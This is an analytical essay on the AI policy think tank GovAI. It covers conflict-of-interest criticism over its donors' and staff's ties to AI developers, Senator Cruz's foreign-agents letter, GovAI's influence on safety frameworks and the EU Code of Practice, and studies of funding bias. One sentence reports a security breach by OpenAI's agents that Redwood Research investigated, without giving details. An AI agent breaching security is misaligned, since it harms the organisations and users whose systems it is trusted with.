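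In reply, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Politico that many of the groups it funds had backed strong regulation over the industry's objections. This is a reasonable answer to Miotti, because a group serving the companies' interests would not ask for rules they dislike. But the reply was about grantees in general, and some strong rules suit large companies. It is also awkward for a think tank accused of being too close to its funders to be defended by one of them.

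More recent critics have made the same charge against effective altruism as a whole. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement's members have become too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let machines inherit the future. Williams wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. GovAI would probably disappoint such a critic even if it had no ties to anyone. In the 2025 annual report, Garfinkel asked how decision-makers can ensure that valuable AI systems "are developed quickly and adopted widely" and how they can protect the public from harm. Someone who wants to stop the companies disagrees with the first aim, and new recusal rules would not settle that disagreement.

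Landau-Taylor (2025) argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the people who most fear AI have so far only sped up its development, and are on course to do so again. Some of GovAI's donors fit this description. Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI when it was small, and Jaan Tallinn invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic. It is hard to know how much slower AI would have developed without them, since Google and Facebook were spending heavily on it anyway. GovAI itself builds no models, so if it has sped up AI, it did so by sending able people to developers or by making the companies look more responsible than they are.

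The most careful version of the charge is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published in late November. It examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that had published an open letter on how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, much as resident inspectors work at nuclear plants. One of the letter's conditions was that the evaluators be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman traced the members' staff and money and found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up evaluators, and that people move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. He did not mention GovAI, but his description fits it well.

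He judged the evaluators by a test that one of them, METR, wrote for itself. METR asks its staff to list every potential conflict of interest and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the work materially less. A minister in 2023 might have read a GovAI paper on testing AI models, then learned that GovAI's president worked for one AI developer and that the main backer of its largest donor owned shares in another. If that made her trust the paper much less, GovAI would have failed the test, even if everything in the paper was correct. GovAI's list would be shorter today because Dafoe left in 2024 and Moskovitz has reportedly transferred his shares.

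Bak-Coleman expected people to reply that some of the billionaires had moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former OpenAI and Anthropic staff had sold their shares. He answered that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions and that legitimacy depends partly on appearances. He asked how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures".

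The oil comparison is a little unfair to the donors. Open Philanthropy was already funding work on AI risk in 2017, four years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, whereas an oil company that sets up a climate institute was usually in the oil business first. But a minister reading the advice now has no particular reason to care which came first. The comparison is also weak because Bak-Coleman did not propose another funder for evaluation. It would be very hard to staff a body that took no money from these donors, hired nobody from the companies and still understood how the companies work.

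This problem could get worse as the donors grow richer. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, an article on the technology news site *The Next Web*, Stan (2026) gave the example of Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents and runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan put the next wave of such funding at $40 billion a year and wrote that it depends on two companies' stock-market listings. If that is right, the salaries of many people who assess AI companies will soon depend on those companies' share prices.

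Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that a supposedly independent UN panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, and that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after Byline Times reported them. GovAI does not appear to have commented publicly on its own donors' shares in Anthropic.

### Donors who steer attention to distant risks

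Other critics object to the research topic these donors fund. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was prominent among those who argued in 2023 that talk of AI ending humanity distracts from the harm AI does now. On this view, AI companies benefit because governments worried about a future superintelligence have less time to address discrimination by hiring software already on sale.

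In October 2023 The Citizens, a British non-profit that does journalism about democracy and data, applied this criticism to particular people. It investigated the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, the body behind the summit's agenda, which soon afterwards became the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. It reported these ties:

| Person | Tie to an AI company | Tie to effective altruist donors |
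|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Worked at OpenAI until 2021 | Advised Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million |
| Matt Clifford | DeepMind's co-founders invested in his firm, Entrepreneur First | None reported |
| Yoshua Bengio | His institute, Mila, received $10 million from Google in three grants | Open Philanthropy gave Mila $2.4 million |
| David Krueger | None reported | About $2.3 million in grants |

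The Citizens concluded that big technology companies and effective altruism had together put far-off risks on the agenda in place of "grave immediate harms". It added that the companies were "pulling up the drawbridge" behind them now that they dominated the market.

It did not mention GovAI, but three of Krueger's funders (Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund) are also among the five main institutional funders that GovAI names on its conflict of interest page.

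The ties are real, but they only weakly support the conclusion. Bengio's institute took Google's money, yet he signed the March 2023 open letter that asked Google and its competitors for a six-month pause, which suggests the money did not buy Google much influence over what he told governments. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, which reported The Citizens' findings, described Krueger as having "personally received" the $2.3 million, but grants to an academic usually pay for students and equipment rather than adding to his personal income. They may still influence which questions he works on.

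The government responded publicly mostly by citing procedure. In its first progress report, the taskforce promised that all appointments would comply with the science department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. According to a press release, the chair, Ian Hogarth, was responsible for dealing with his own conflicts. Byline Times asked the department what the policy meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but the department did not respond. GovAI's critics face the same difficulty, since neither GovAI nor the taskforce showed outsiders how it had applied its conflict-of-interest rule.

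The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is very critical of large technology companies, later made a similar argument about policy as a whole. It said that concern about existential risk "often eclipsed" the material harms of corporate control of AI and drew attention away from enforcing existing laws. Clarke's article is one of its sources. AI Now also pointed out that Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" and, within fifteen months, was lobbying against a minor safety provision. The 2023 agreement between companies and safety researchers, which critics had found so suspicious, therefore did not last long.

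GovAI's work in 2025 was not all about catastrophes. Sam Manning and colleagues, for example, ran a randomised trial of AI tools in legal work and found productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most of the tasks they tested. Other GovAI papers dealt with public opinion and with sharing AI's benefits between countries. But Aitken and AI Now had discrimination, privacy and market power in mind, and none of the 28 papers on that year's list has any of these subjects in its title. GovAI seems to have broadened its work towards economics more than towards its critics' concerns.

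The focus on distant risks has also drawn criticism from the American right. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, attacked what he called a "doomer industrial complex" of groups funded by Open Philanthropy. He thought they were frightening the public into supporting regulation that would hold the industry back. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that technology had greatly improved human lives, that AI could do so too but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them.

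Open Philanthropy had given Politico a rather different answer in 2023. It was then responding to critics who thought its grantees too soft on AI companies, and it stressed that many of them defied the industry. This time it stressed AI's benefits, because the critic thought the grantees too hard on the companies. Press offices commonly fit their answers to the criticism, and both answers may well be true, but readers learn little from either about a particular grantee such as GovAI.

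By September 2026 several senior US officials had also attacked effective altruism. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that its under-secretary for research, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The article presents these attacks as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to new laws. The attacks may not have worked, since 63% of Americans in a recent poll thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

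None of those remarks was about GovAI, but an official could easily extend them to it. Toby Ord, who sat on GovAI's board until this year, co-founded Giving What We Can, one of the movement's first organisations. However, GovAI lists the Department of War among the places where its alumni work.

In October 2026 the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, went further and alleged a "premeditated effort". Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, wrote about an open letter in which 1,300 employees of American AI companies had asked the government to slow down automated AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight and Encode, had helped to organise the letter, and Wang traced them to effective altruism through donors, past jobs, political donations and, in one case, a staff member's account on the Effective Altruism Forum. These links are decent evidence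 that the people involved know and agree with each other, but poor evidence of a plan, because people who agree will often do the same thing in the same month without arranging it.

Bak-Coleman's article, published a month later, also discusses Guidelight, and both articles mention its chief executive, Page Hedley. Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, was a fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which GovAI director Helen Toner now runs, and then worked at Longview Philanthropy, a GovAI donor. Wang sees Hedley's career as connecting Guidelight to a movement that wants to slow AI companies down, while Bak-Coleman thinks it makes Guidelight too close to the companies to judge them.

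The two sides are mostly criticising GovAI for different things, so their criticisms don't cancel out. A group could depend too much on people who own shares in Anthropic and also exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. Each charge needs its own evidence, and being criticised from both sides doesn't show that an organisation is doing something right, though organisations in that position often claim it does.

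### Senator Cruz and the foreign agents law

In November 2024 GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute held a conference in San Francisco on developers' safety frameworks. That week Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, wrote to the attorney general, Merrick Garland, to ask whether GovAI had registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The law generally requires anyone who does political work in the United States on behalf of a "foreign principal", such as a foreign government, to register with the Justice Department and disclose the relationship, the activities and the pay.

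Cruz's letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, lists a good deal of political work by GovAI. GovAI had answered US agencies' requests for comment, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and met policymakers in Washington. It belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Draft federal guidance on preventing the misuse of AI models cited GovAI several times, and Cruz inferred from this that GovAI had helped to shape the document. Several of these facts came from GovAI's annual report, so Cruz would have found it harder to accuse an organisation that published less about itself.

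FARA defines political activity as almost anything meant to influence US policy. GovAI exists to inform policy, so Cruz was probably right on this point. FARA exempts academic work, but he argued that the exemption covers only people who do nothing else.

Cruz had a weaker case that GovAI acted for a foreign principal. He pointed out that it did research with the British institute, that its leaders lived in Britain and that most of its directors were foreign citizens. He cited no payment or instruction from the British government. GovAI's largest donor is American, and its published donor lists for 2023 and 2024 include no government. Cruz also called GovAI "a 'principal of a foreign agent'", but the duty to register falls on the agent, not the principal.

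Cruz also got GovAI's legal structure backwards in the letter, calling the American branch "merely a shell subsidiary" of a British organisation. The American charity is the parent, and the British company is its subsidiary. He took the directors' citizenship from the British company register, which covers only the subsidiary.

A critic could repair the argument by pointing to FARA's definition of a foreign principal, which includes organisations whose main place of business is abroad. GovAI's main office was in Oxford in 2024, so GovAI staff who lobbied in Washington might have been agents of GovAI itself, whoever paid for it. This would be a much less serious accusation than working for a foreign government, and it could apply to many foreign think tanks that send researchers to meet American officials.

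Cruz did not mention Dafoe, Google DeepMind or Open Philanthropy. He had no complaint about GovAI's ties to American AI companies, because he thought GovAI was a danger to them. In the press release that accompanied the letter, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), his office warned that copying Europe's approach would hurt the technology industry in Texas. He also objected that GovAI counted unemployment and inequality among AI's risks, which he took as a sign of "left-wing social policy". By contrast, critics like The Citizens had complained that people in GovAI's circle paid too little attention to such problems.

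FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* includes GovAI's reply. A spokesperson said GovAI knew of the request and would cooperate fully with the authorities if required. The spokesperson also called it "a strictly independent organisation" committed to acting responsibly and transparently. The statement leaves out whether GovAI thought it had to register. Stating who funded GovAI and which of its two companies owned the other would have answered more of the letter.

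Cruz asked the Justice Department for three things by 12 December 2024: proof of any registration by GovAI, the department's correspondence with GovAI about registering, and any communications with GovAI or other "foreign counterparts" under a departmental AI initiative. The department did not immediately respond to FedScoop. The Washington law firm Wiley summarised the letter for clients in early December in an alert titled *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

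There is no public sign that the department ever acted on it. Garland left office in January 2025, and his successor soon changed how the department enforces the law. According to *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, a review of 2025 by the law firm Saul Ewing, a departmental memo limited criminal charges to conduct that resembles traditional espionage and directed the unit in charge to concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance. Holding a conference with an allied government bears little resemblance to espionage. A civil case remained possible, and Cruz could have pressed the matter after he became chairman of his committee that January.

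In July 2026 six members of the House of Representatives asked the Justice Department to investigate groups with foreign links that oppose American AI infrastructure, but their letter does not mention GovAI or Britain (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). It is about China and other adversaries, and in particular a network of left-wing non-profits around the businessman Neville Roy Singham.

GovAI continued to work on American policy after Cruz's letter. Its report for 2025 does not mention the letter, but it describes GovAI's first fellowship in Washington, two new scholars who work on US policy, and talks with policymakers about promoting American exports and about the cost of building data centres in the United States. Little of this work seems to fit Cruz's concern about left-wing social policy.

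## Did the ties make GovAI's work more useful to policymakers?

The ties probably made GovAI's work on safety frameworks more useful to policymakers, because it helps to know how developers test and release their models. They are a weaker explanation for GovAI's influence as a whole. Its staff have worked on loan inside ministries, it began studying advanced AI years before most officials did, and some of its research seems to have reached governments without a co-author from a developer.

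### The argument for closeness

The argument that the ties helped is based on developers knowing things that outsiders don't. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper on frontier AI that a regulator without good information may aim at the wrong targets or make rules that backfire. In a January 2024 *Lawfare* article, Anderljung and Korinek wrote that "industry has far more technical expertise than the regulator".

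Researchers who learn some of what developers know can propose rules that work in practice. For example, a law might require a company to get a licence before it releases a model. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that companies often use a model internally and pay testers to try it well before release, and that someone could steal it in the meantime. A licence at release might therefore come too late. Someone who has watched a model go through these stages is more likely to notice this problem than someone who has seen only the launch.

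Outsiders could have noticed it too, since OpenAI disclosed in March 2023 that GPT-4 had finished training seven months earlier. Contacts at a developer are most useful when the company has published nothing on the subject. But GovAI can rarely cite unpublished information in a public paper, so readers can't tell how much that information contributed.

The last step in the argument is that companies are more likely to adopt practices they helped shape. Anderljung and colleagues expected developers, working with academics and civil society, to try out safety practices that could become standards and later law. A company that already follows a practice has less reason to fight a law requiring it, and lawmakers can see that the practice is feasible.

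Governments can also get information out of companies through disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which the same paper recommends. They had few such powers over AI developers in 2023, so an adviser's contacts at the companies partly made up for the lack. Those contacts should matter less as reporting laws take effect.

### The 2023 paper and the word "frontier"

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rather than a developer, reportedly presented the 2023 paper to the prime minister's office. Jess Whittlestone, one of the paper's lead authors, worked at the think tank. Having authors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have made officials keener to listen, but there is no public account of what they did with the paper. The think tank also had its own connections in government, and its *Our Work* (2024) says it was still advising the technology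 ministry on frontier AI regulation in spring 2024.

GovAI reported that expert testimony to both houses of the US Congress had cited the paper. It linked to *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), for a Senate subcommittee in July, and *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (2023), for a House subcommittee in December. Bengio ran an academic institute and Hammond worked at a think tank, so the paper evidently appealed to people outside the companies. GovAI also lists a citation in the interim international scientific report on AI safety, but Bengio chaired that report, so two of the three citations are in documents he wrote or chaired.

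A citation in testimony suggests that a witness found the paper useful, but senators may not have read it. Comparing its proposals with later policy is a better test. The paper called for developers to register and report on their most advanced models, and President Biden ordered something similar in October 2023. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it from theft and what their safety tests found. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The paper also considered licences for frontier models, but none of the United States, Britain or the EU had introduced such licences by the end of 2025.

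Even the match with Biden's order is weak evidence of influence, because many people were proposing similar rules at the time. The paper quotes Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, calling for a licensing regime.

The word "frontier" spread further than any of the proposals. Anderljung and Korinek wrote that the paper had introduced the term for highly capable, general-purpose models that might threaten public safety. Two weeks after the paper came out, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used the word in its advice to the White House (*Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, 2023). Six days later, and a day after Bengio's Senate hearing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, according to Glenn's *The need for AGI regulation* (2023). By October, Hogarth (2023) was reporting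 to the British government as chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, formerly the Foundation Model Taskforce.

The ties probably helped here. One of the paper's authors worked at the Washington think tank, and Anderljung had a second post there. Other authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It would be unusual for a white paper by outsiders to supply the name of an industry body within three weeks. But the companies' staff could have already been using the word and brought it to the paper.

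Britain also changed the meaning of "frontier." Anderljung and colleagues used it for models that could have dangerous capabilities. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) used it for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, whether or not they are dangerous. An official could therefore use the term without accepting any of Anderljung and colleagues' proposals.

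### How safety frameworks became law

GovAI's work on safety frameworks better supports the argument that close ties to developers made its research more useful. The 2023 paper proposed that developers assess a model's risks, bring in outside experts, use the results to decide on release, and monitor for new dangers afterwards. In GovAI's survey of the same year, 98% of the 51 experts who replied agreed at least somewhat that the leading companies should test for dangerous capabilities before release and let third parties audit their models. Some of the 51 worked at those companies, which is useful for an official to know because a developer can't as easily call a measure unworkable when its own staff support it. GovAI says it shared the results widely with policymakers in the EU and Britain.

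| Date | What happened | GovAI's known part |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic published the first major safety framework | None reported |
| December 2023 | OpenAI published a trial version of its own | None reported |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind published one; days later, 16 companies promised in Seoul to write them | Its staff attended the Seoul summit; its president worked at Google DeepMind |
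| Later in 2024 | Companies drafted and revised frameworks | Feedback, a grading rubric and a conference |
| July 2025 | The EU published its Code of Practice | Anderljung was a vice-chair |
| September 2025 | California passed a law on frontier AI | None reported |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signed a similar law | None reported |

GovAI describes its advice to companies in 2024 as coming "in the wake of their commitment", so this work cannot explain why they made it. GovAI did not start the idea either. The evaluator METR was publicly promoting such policies in the month Anthropic published its own.

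Dafoe is a partial exception. He was still GovAI's president when he and two others signed Google DeepMind's announcement of its framework. But he signed as a DeepMind employee, and the company could presumably have had his help even if he had no role at GovAI.

GovAI's closeness to developers was probably useful to policymakers after the Seoul summit. Someone who has discussed safety frameworks with several companies can tell an official that one company's threshold is much vaguer than another's, or that a test they all promise to run doesn't exist yet. GovAI reported that in 2025 it commented on companies' frameworks and talked to policymakers who were trying to understand them. However, this is GovAI's own account, in a report that also thanks donors and sets out its plans for growth, and the report doesn't name any official who changed a rule as a result.

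The later laws made a voluntary practice mandatory, much as the 2023 paper had predicted. California requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents. New York's law has similar aims. A company that had written a good framework after Seoul already had much of what California required.

But GovAI doesn't seem to have had much to do with the state laws. Its account of its American policy work in 2025 covers exports, data centres and how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs. GovAI had far better access in Britain, where it held a workshop in October 2024 on planned frontier AI legislation, but the government had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. California had rules before Britain did, so access to officials was not enough to produce them.

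In 2026 GovAI planned to study how companies can comply with the new laws, including how auditors should check compliance and how companies should assess the risk that a model manipulates people. Close contact with developers will probably be more useful for this than it was for getting the laws passed, because compliance depends on details of how each company works.

### The EU's Code of Practice

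Anderljung's role in the EU gave GovAI its most direct part in writing rules. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose this risk. A Code of Practice covers these duties, and Anderljung was one of two vice-chairs of its working group on companies' internal risk management and governance. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group.

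The European Commission published the final Code in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires a company that signs to write a safety framework and send it to the EU's AI Office. Before releasing a model, the company must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and it must send the AI Office a report on each model. It must report serious incidents and, in many cases, let independent evaluators test the model.

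OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral all signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any part, although it had joined the Seoul commitments and published its own framework.

These signatures are some evidence that the Code's demands were workable, but weaker evidence that friendly relations with the drafters won the companies over, because the AI Act bound them whether or not they signed, and signing gave them a simpler way to show compliance. Google signed while warning that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe. Meta's refusal shows that a company can accept a practice when it is voluntary and still resist when a regulator asks for it.

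It is hard to know which parts of the Code are Anderljung's. The Commission presented it as the work of 13 independent experts, who took comments from more than 1,000 participants. These included the developers, who could therefore explain their practices to the drafters directly.

His research may have qualified him for the job as much as his contacts did. In 2024 he and four co-authors, none of them known to work at a frontier developer at the time, published a paper on when regulators should set broad principles and when they should write detailed rules. The people drafting the Code had to make that choice repeatedly. Other GovAI staff advised the Commission's research service on which models the Act should cover. That work depended more on knowledge of the Act than on contacts at OpenAI.

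### Loans to government, an early start and money

GovAI probably gained more of its influence in Britain by lending staff to government than through its ties to developers. Some of its staff were working in the technology ministry in 2023, the year of the summit. It later sent two people to the OECD to support its long-range planning unit.

Someone seconded to a ministry learns what the minister has to decide next week and which official is writing the advice. That knowledge is also private, but it comes from the government rather than the companies. GovAI wrote that its memos and secondments in 2023 allowed it to take part in the international work Britain was leading. It did not mention its contacts at developers in that account.

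GovAI also benefited from starting early. In a report from the AI Safety Institute (2024), its chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled that the technology ministry had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. By then GovAI had been working on AI policy for seven years. The ministry had five months to prepare a world summit, and with one researcher it would have needed GovAI's help even if GovAI had had no ties to DeepMind.

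Lennart Heim's career shows how early specialisation could make a researcher useful to policymakers. He came to GovAI as a winter fellow with little experience and began working on the governance of computing power before many others. Within two years, according to GovAI, policymakers were regularly asking for his advice. He also wrote with OpenAI staff, so ties to a developer may explain part of that demand.

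The British government did value experience at AI developers. When the Frontier AI Taskforce announced Jade Leung's move from OpenAI in October 2023, it also highlighted its researchers' combined 150 years of experience with frontier AI. But a government that can hire directly from OpenAI has less need for a think tank with contacts there.

Money made all of this easier. A civil servant who needs a memo quickly will go to an institute with someone free to write it, and GovAI's donors paid for such people. GovAI describes itself as "hosting" the two staff on loan to the OECD, which suggests that it paid them too. An institute with the same contacts at DeepMind but less money would have had less time for officials.

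### What happened without developers' authors?

If co-authors from AI developers were essential, GovAI's papers without them should have reached policymakers much less often. The best comparison is its 2023 report on open-sourcing, which means putting a model online for anyone to download. Elizabeth Seger led the report and had 21 co-authors, none of whom is known to have worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. They argued that open-sourcing some highly capable models might soon be too dangerous, and suggested other ways to keep the benefits of openness.

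GovAI says the report came up in the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and formed the basis of a forthcoming OECD report. That is at least as impressive as the citations of the frontier paper. Seger later moved to Demos, a British think tank, and in January 2024 prepared the background reading for a discussion on national AI strategy that Demos held with GovAI (Seger 2024, *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024*).

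So a paper apparently doesn't need authors who work at AI developers to get officials' attention. The comparison is imperfect, because the authors without jobs at developers still worked with GovAI colleagues who knew people there, and may have learned things from those contacts that improved the report. It is also only one report, and GovAI highlighted it because it did well.

In 2023 Heim and Janet Egan proposed that companies renting out computing power should verify who their customers are, as banks do. GovAI's annual report mentions this paper among work on measures "now being explored by the US government", and links to a presidential order about verifying cloud customers. The order dates from January 2021, more than two years before the paper. GovAI didn't claim to have inspired the order, but a reader who saw only the annual report could easily think it had.

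Nobody has measured what would have happened without GovAI or without its ties. GovAI has tried to answer a similar question about its fellowship in a 2024 survey, where former fellows estimated on average that the programme had brought their careers forward by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. These are guesses by people who benefited, but they are at least estimates of the difference the programme made. GovAI reports no such survey of officials. It could ask the civil servants it advised which recommendations they used, whether they could have got the same advice elsewhere, and whether any of the advice depended on something GovAI had learned from a developer.

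## Did the ties tilt GovAI's research towards developers?

Many of GovAI's papers propose measures that would require developers to spend time and money, and those co-written by developers' staff don't propose noticeably less than the others. The signs of a tilt are subtler. In a sample of ten papers, only one focuses on a fault in companies' existing policies, and the group mostly assumes that companies will keep building more powerful models. GovAI's best-known proposal, licences for frontier models, is hard to classify because it would have restricted the largest developers but might also have protected them from competitors.

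### How research can lean without anyone lying

Suppose a researcher has six months to study either how developers should test their models or whether a few developers have too much market power. She chooses the first because friends at Google DeepMind can help her with it, and she does the work honestly. Readers would find nothing wrong with her paper, so the influence would show only in the subjects the institute leaves out. None of the titles of GovAI's 2025 papers refers to market power, which fits this pattern, though a small institute has to leave most subjects to others.

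Signs of softened wording in a paper include "developers could consider" in place of "developers must", and a mild summary after pages of worrying evidence. A reader can also compare what someone co-writes with a developer's staff to what the same person says alone. Cautious wording is good practice when the evidence is thin, so it is suspicious only if the evidence supported a stronger claim.

A researcher who fears that a company will stop answering her emails, or won't hire her next year, may still criticise "some developers", but she is less likely to name one. Over many papers, this fear would lead to general criticism and to standards that nobody applies to actual companies. Researchers might also write more bluntly once they have secure jobs elsewhere.

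Shared assumptions are the hardest to detect because they affect everyone at an institute, whoever their co-authors are. If all of GovAI's papers leaned the same way, comparing the joint papers with the rest would show no difference. To detect such an assumption, a reader would need to find someone outside GovAI who rejects it and then check whether GovAI's researchers ever argue for it.

### What studies of other industries found

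Medicine has the best evidence on biased research, because thousands of trials address the same kind of question and most of them disclose who paid. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, examined the issue in 2017 in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The review covers 75 papers, each of which compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the total number of trials compared at more than 8,000.

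The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the first result as moderate-quality evidence and the second as low-quality. They had only four papers on harms and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference there.

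The sponsored studies were no worse than the others by the usual standards. They handled randomisation and missing patients about as well, and more often reported that patients and doctors did not know who was getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often (risk ratio 0.83). Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, and her colleagues suggested several explanations, including "spin" in the write-up and how sponsors frame the question, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017).

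This part of the review applies quite well to GovAI. Finding no errors in a GovAI paper does not rule out a lean towards developers. The size of the effect does not apply, because the companies in the review were paying for research on their own products, whereas GovAI accepts no company donations and its donors' stakes in developers are a more distant connection. It is also much harder to tell which AI policy favours OpenAI than which result favours a drug's maker.

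*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compared industry-sponsored trials with and without authors from industry. Results favoured the sponsor in 301 of the 329 trials with at least one such author (91.5%) and in 63 of the 80 without one (78.8%). Companies sponsored the trials in both groups, so funding alone does not explain the gap. But companies may assign their own staff to the trials they most expect to succeed, in which case the authors' employment would not have caused the gap.

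GovAI's work is more like reviewing existing evidence than running drug trials. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998), examined 106 such articles. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). After Barnes and Bero allowed for the articles' quality, topic, year and peer-review status, a tie to the industry was the only factor that predicted the conclusion.

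That is a huge difference between people reading much the same evidence, and it suggests that ties matter more where authors have more room for judgement, as they do in policy papers. But tobacco companies could have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, so the gap does not show that the ties changed anyone's mind. Tobacco companies wanted to hear that their product was safe, whereas GovAI and the heads of several AI companies agree that advanced AI could be very dangerous. A GovAI paper that leaned towards developers would therefore probably acknowledge the danger and suggest that companies like these are the right ones to manage it.

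*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares the methods of large technology companies with those of the tobacco industry. It examines how companies use university funding to look socially responsible, influence events and decisions, shape scientists' research plans, and find receptive academics they can use. The forum commenter ofer recommended an interview about the paper in the discussion under GovAI's 2021 announcement. The paper's argument is mainly about funding, but a company can also look responsible by having its staff co-write a paper on safety, and it can find receptive researchers by working with them. The comparison shows how influence could work, but not that it changed particular findings.

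In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss and colleagues (2025) compared the topics of 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities, drawn from a set of 9,439 papers on generative AI. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and focused less on problems that appear in use, such as bias. GovAI's work on risk management has a similar emphasis. Its researchers may have adopted this emphasis from the companies, or both may think that dangerous models are best caught before anyone can use them.

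### Ten GovAI papers

The ten papers in the table illustrate the range of what GovAI's researchers have wanted from developers, but they are too few to establish a trend and are not a random sample.

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Freund proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop some of its research. Other developers would hear about the failure and stop related work too, and nobody would resume until they had adequate safeguards. A 2024 rubric by Alaga, Freund and Markus Anderljung lets outsiders grade a company's safety framework from A to F on seven criteria. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Freund, Anderljung and three others, is about how specific a regulator's requirements should be. Marie Buhl and colleagues wrote *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* the same year. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews* (2025), by Aidan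 Homewood and colleagues, discusses how outsiders could check whether a company follows its own framework.

In the table, a paper counts as critical of companies only if the criticism is part of its main argument, not a passing example. For instance, Anderljung and colleagues mention that users leaked Meta's LLaMA model within a week of its announcement, but this does not count because they use it to illustrate how fast models spread.

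| Paper | What developers would have to do | Criticises particular companies? | Co-author at a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) | Assess risks, admit outside testers, report to government and possibly get a licence | No | Yes |
| *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) | Test for dangerous capabilities, and delay or stop training after bad results | No | Yes |
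| *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) | Stop some research when their own or a competitor's model fails a test | No | No |
| The open-sourcing report (2023) | Assess risks before putting a model online for download, and hold some models back | No | None known |
| *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) | Report large training projects and perhaps accept limits on chips | No | Yes |
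| *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) | Face outside grades for their safety policies | No | No |
| *From Principles to Rules* (2024) | Follow broad safety principles, some of which would become detailed rules | No | None known |
| *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) | Make a structured argument that a model is safe enough | No | None known |
| *Third-Party Compliance Reviews* (2025) | Let outsiders check whether they follow their own safety frameworks | No | None known |
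| *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) | Rethink policies that allow weaker safeguards after a competitor's release | Yes, their existing policies | No |

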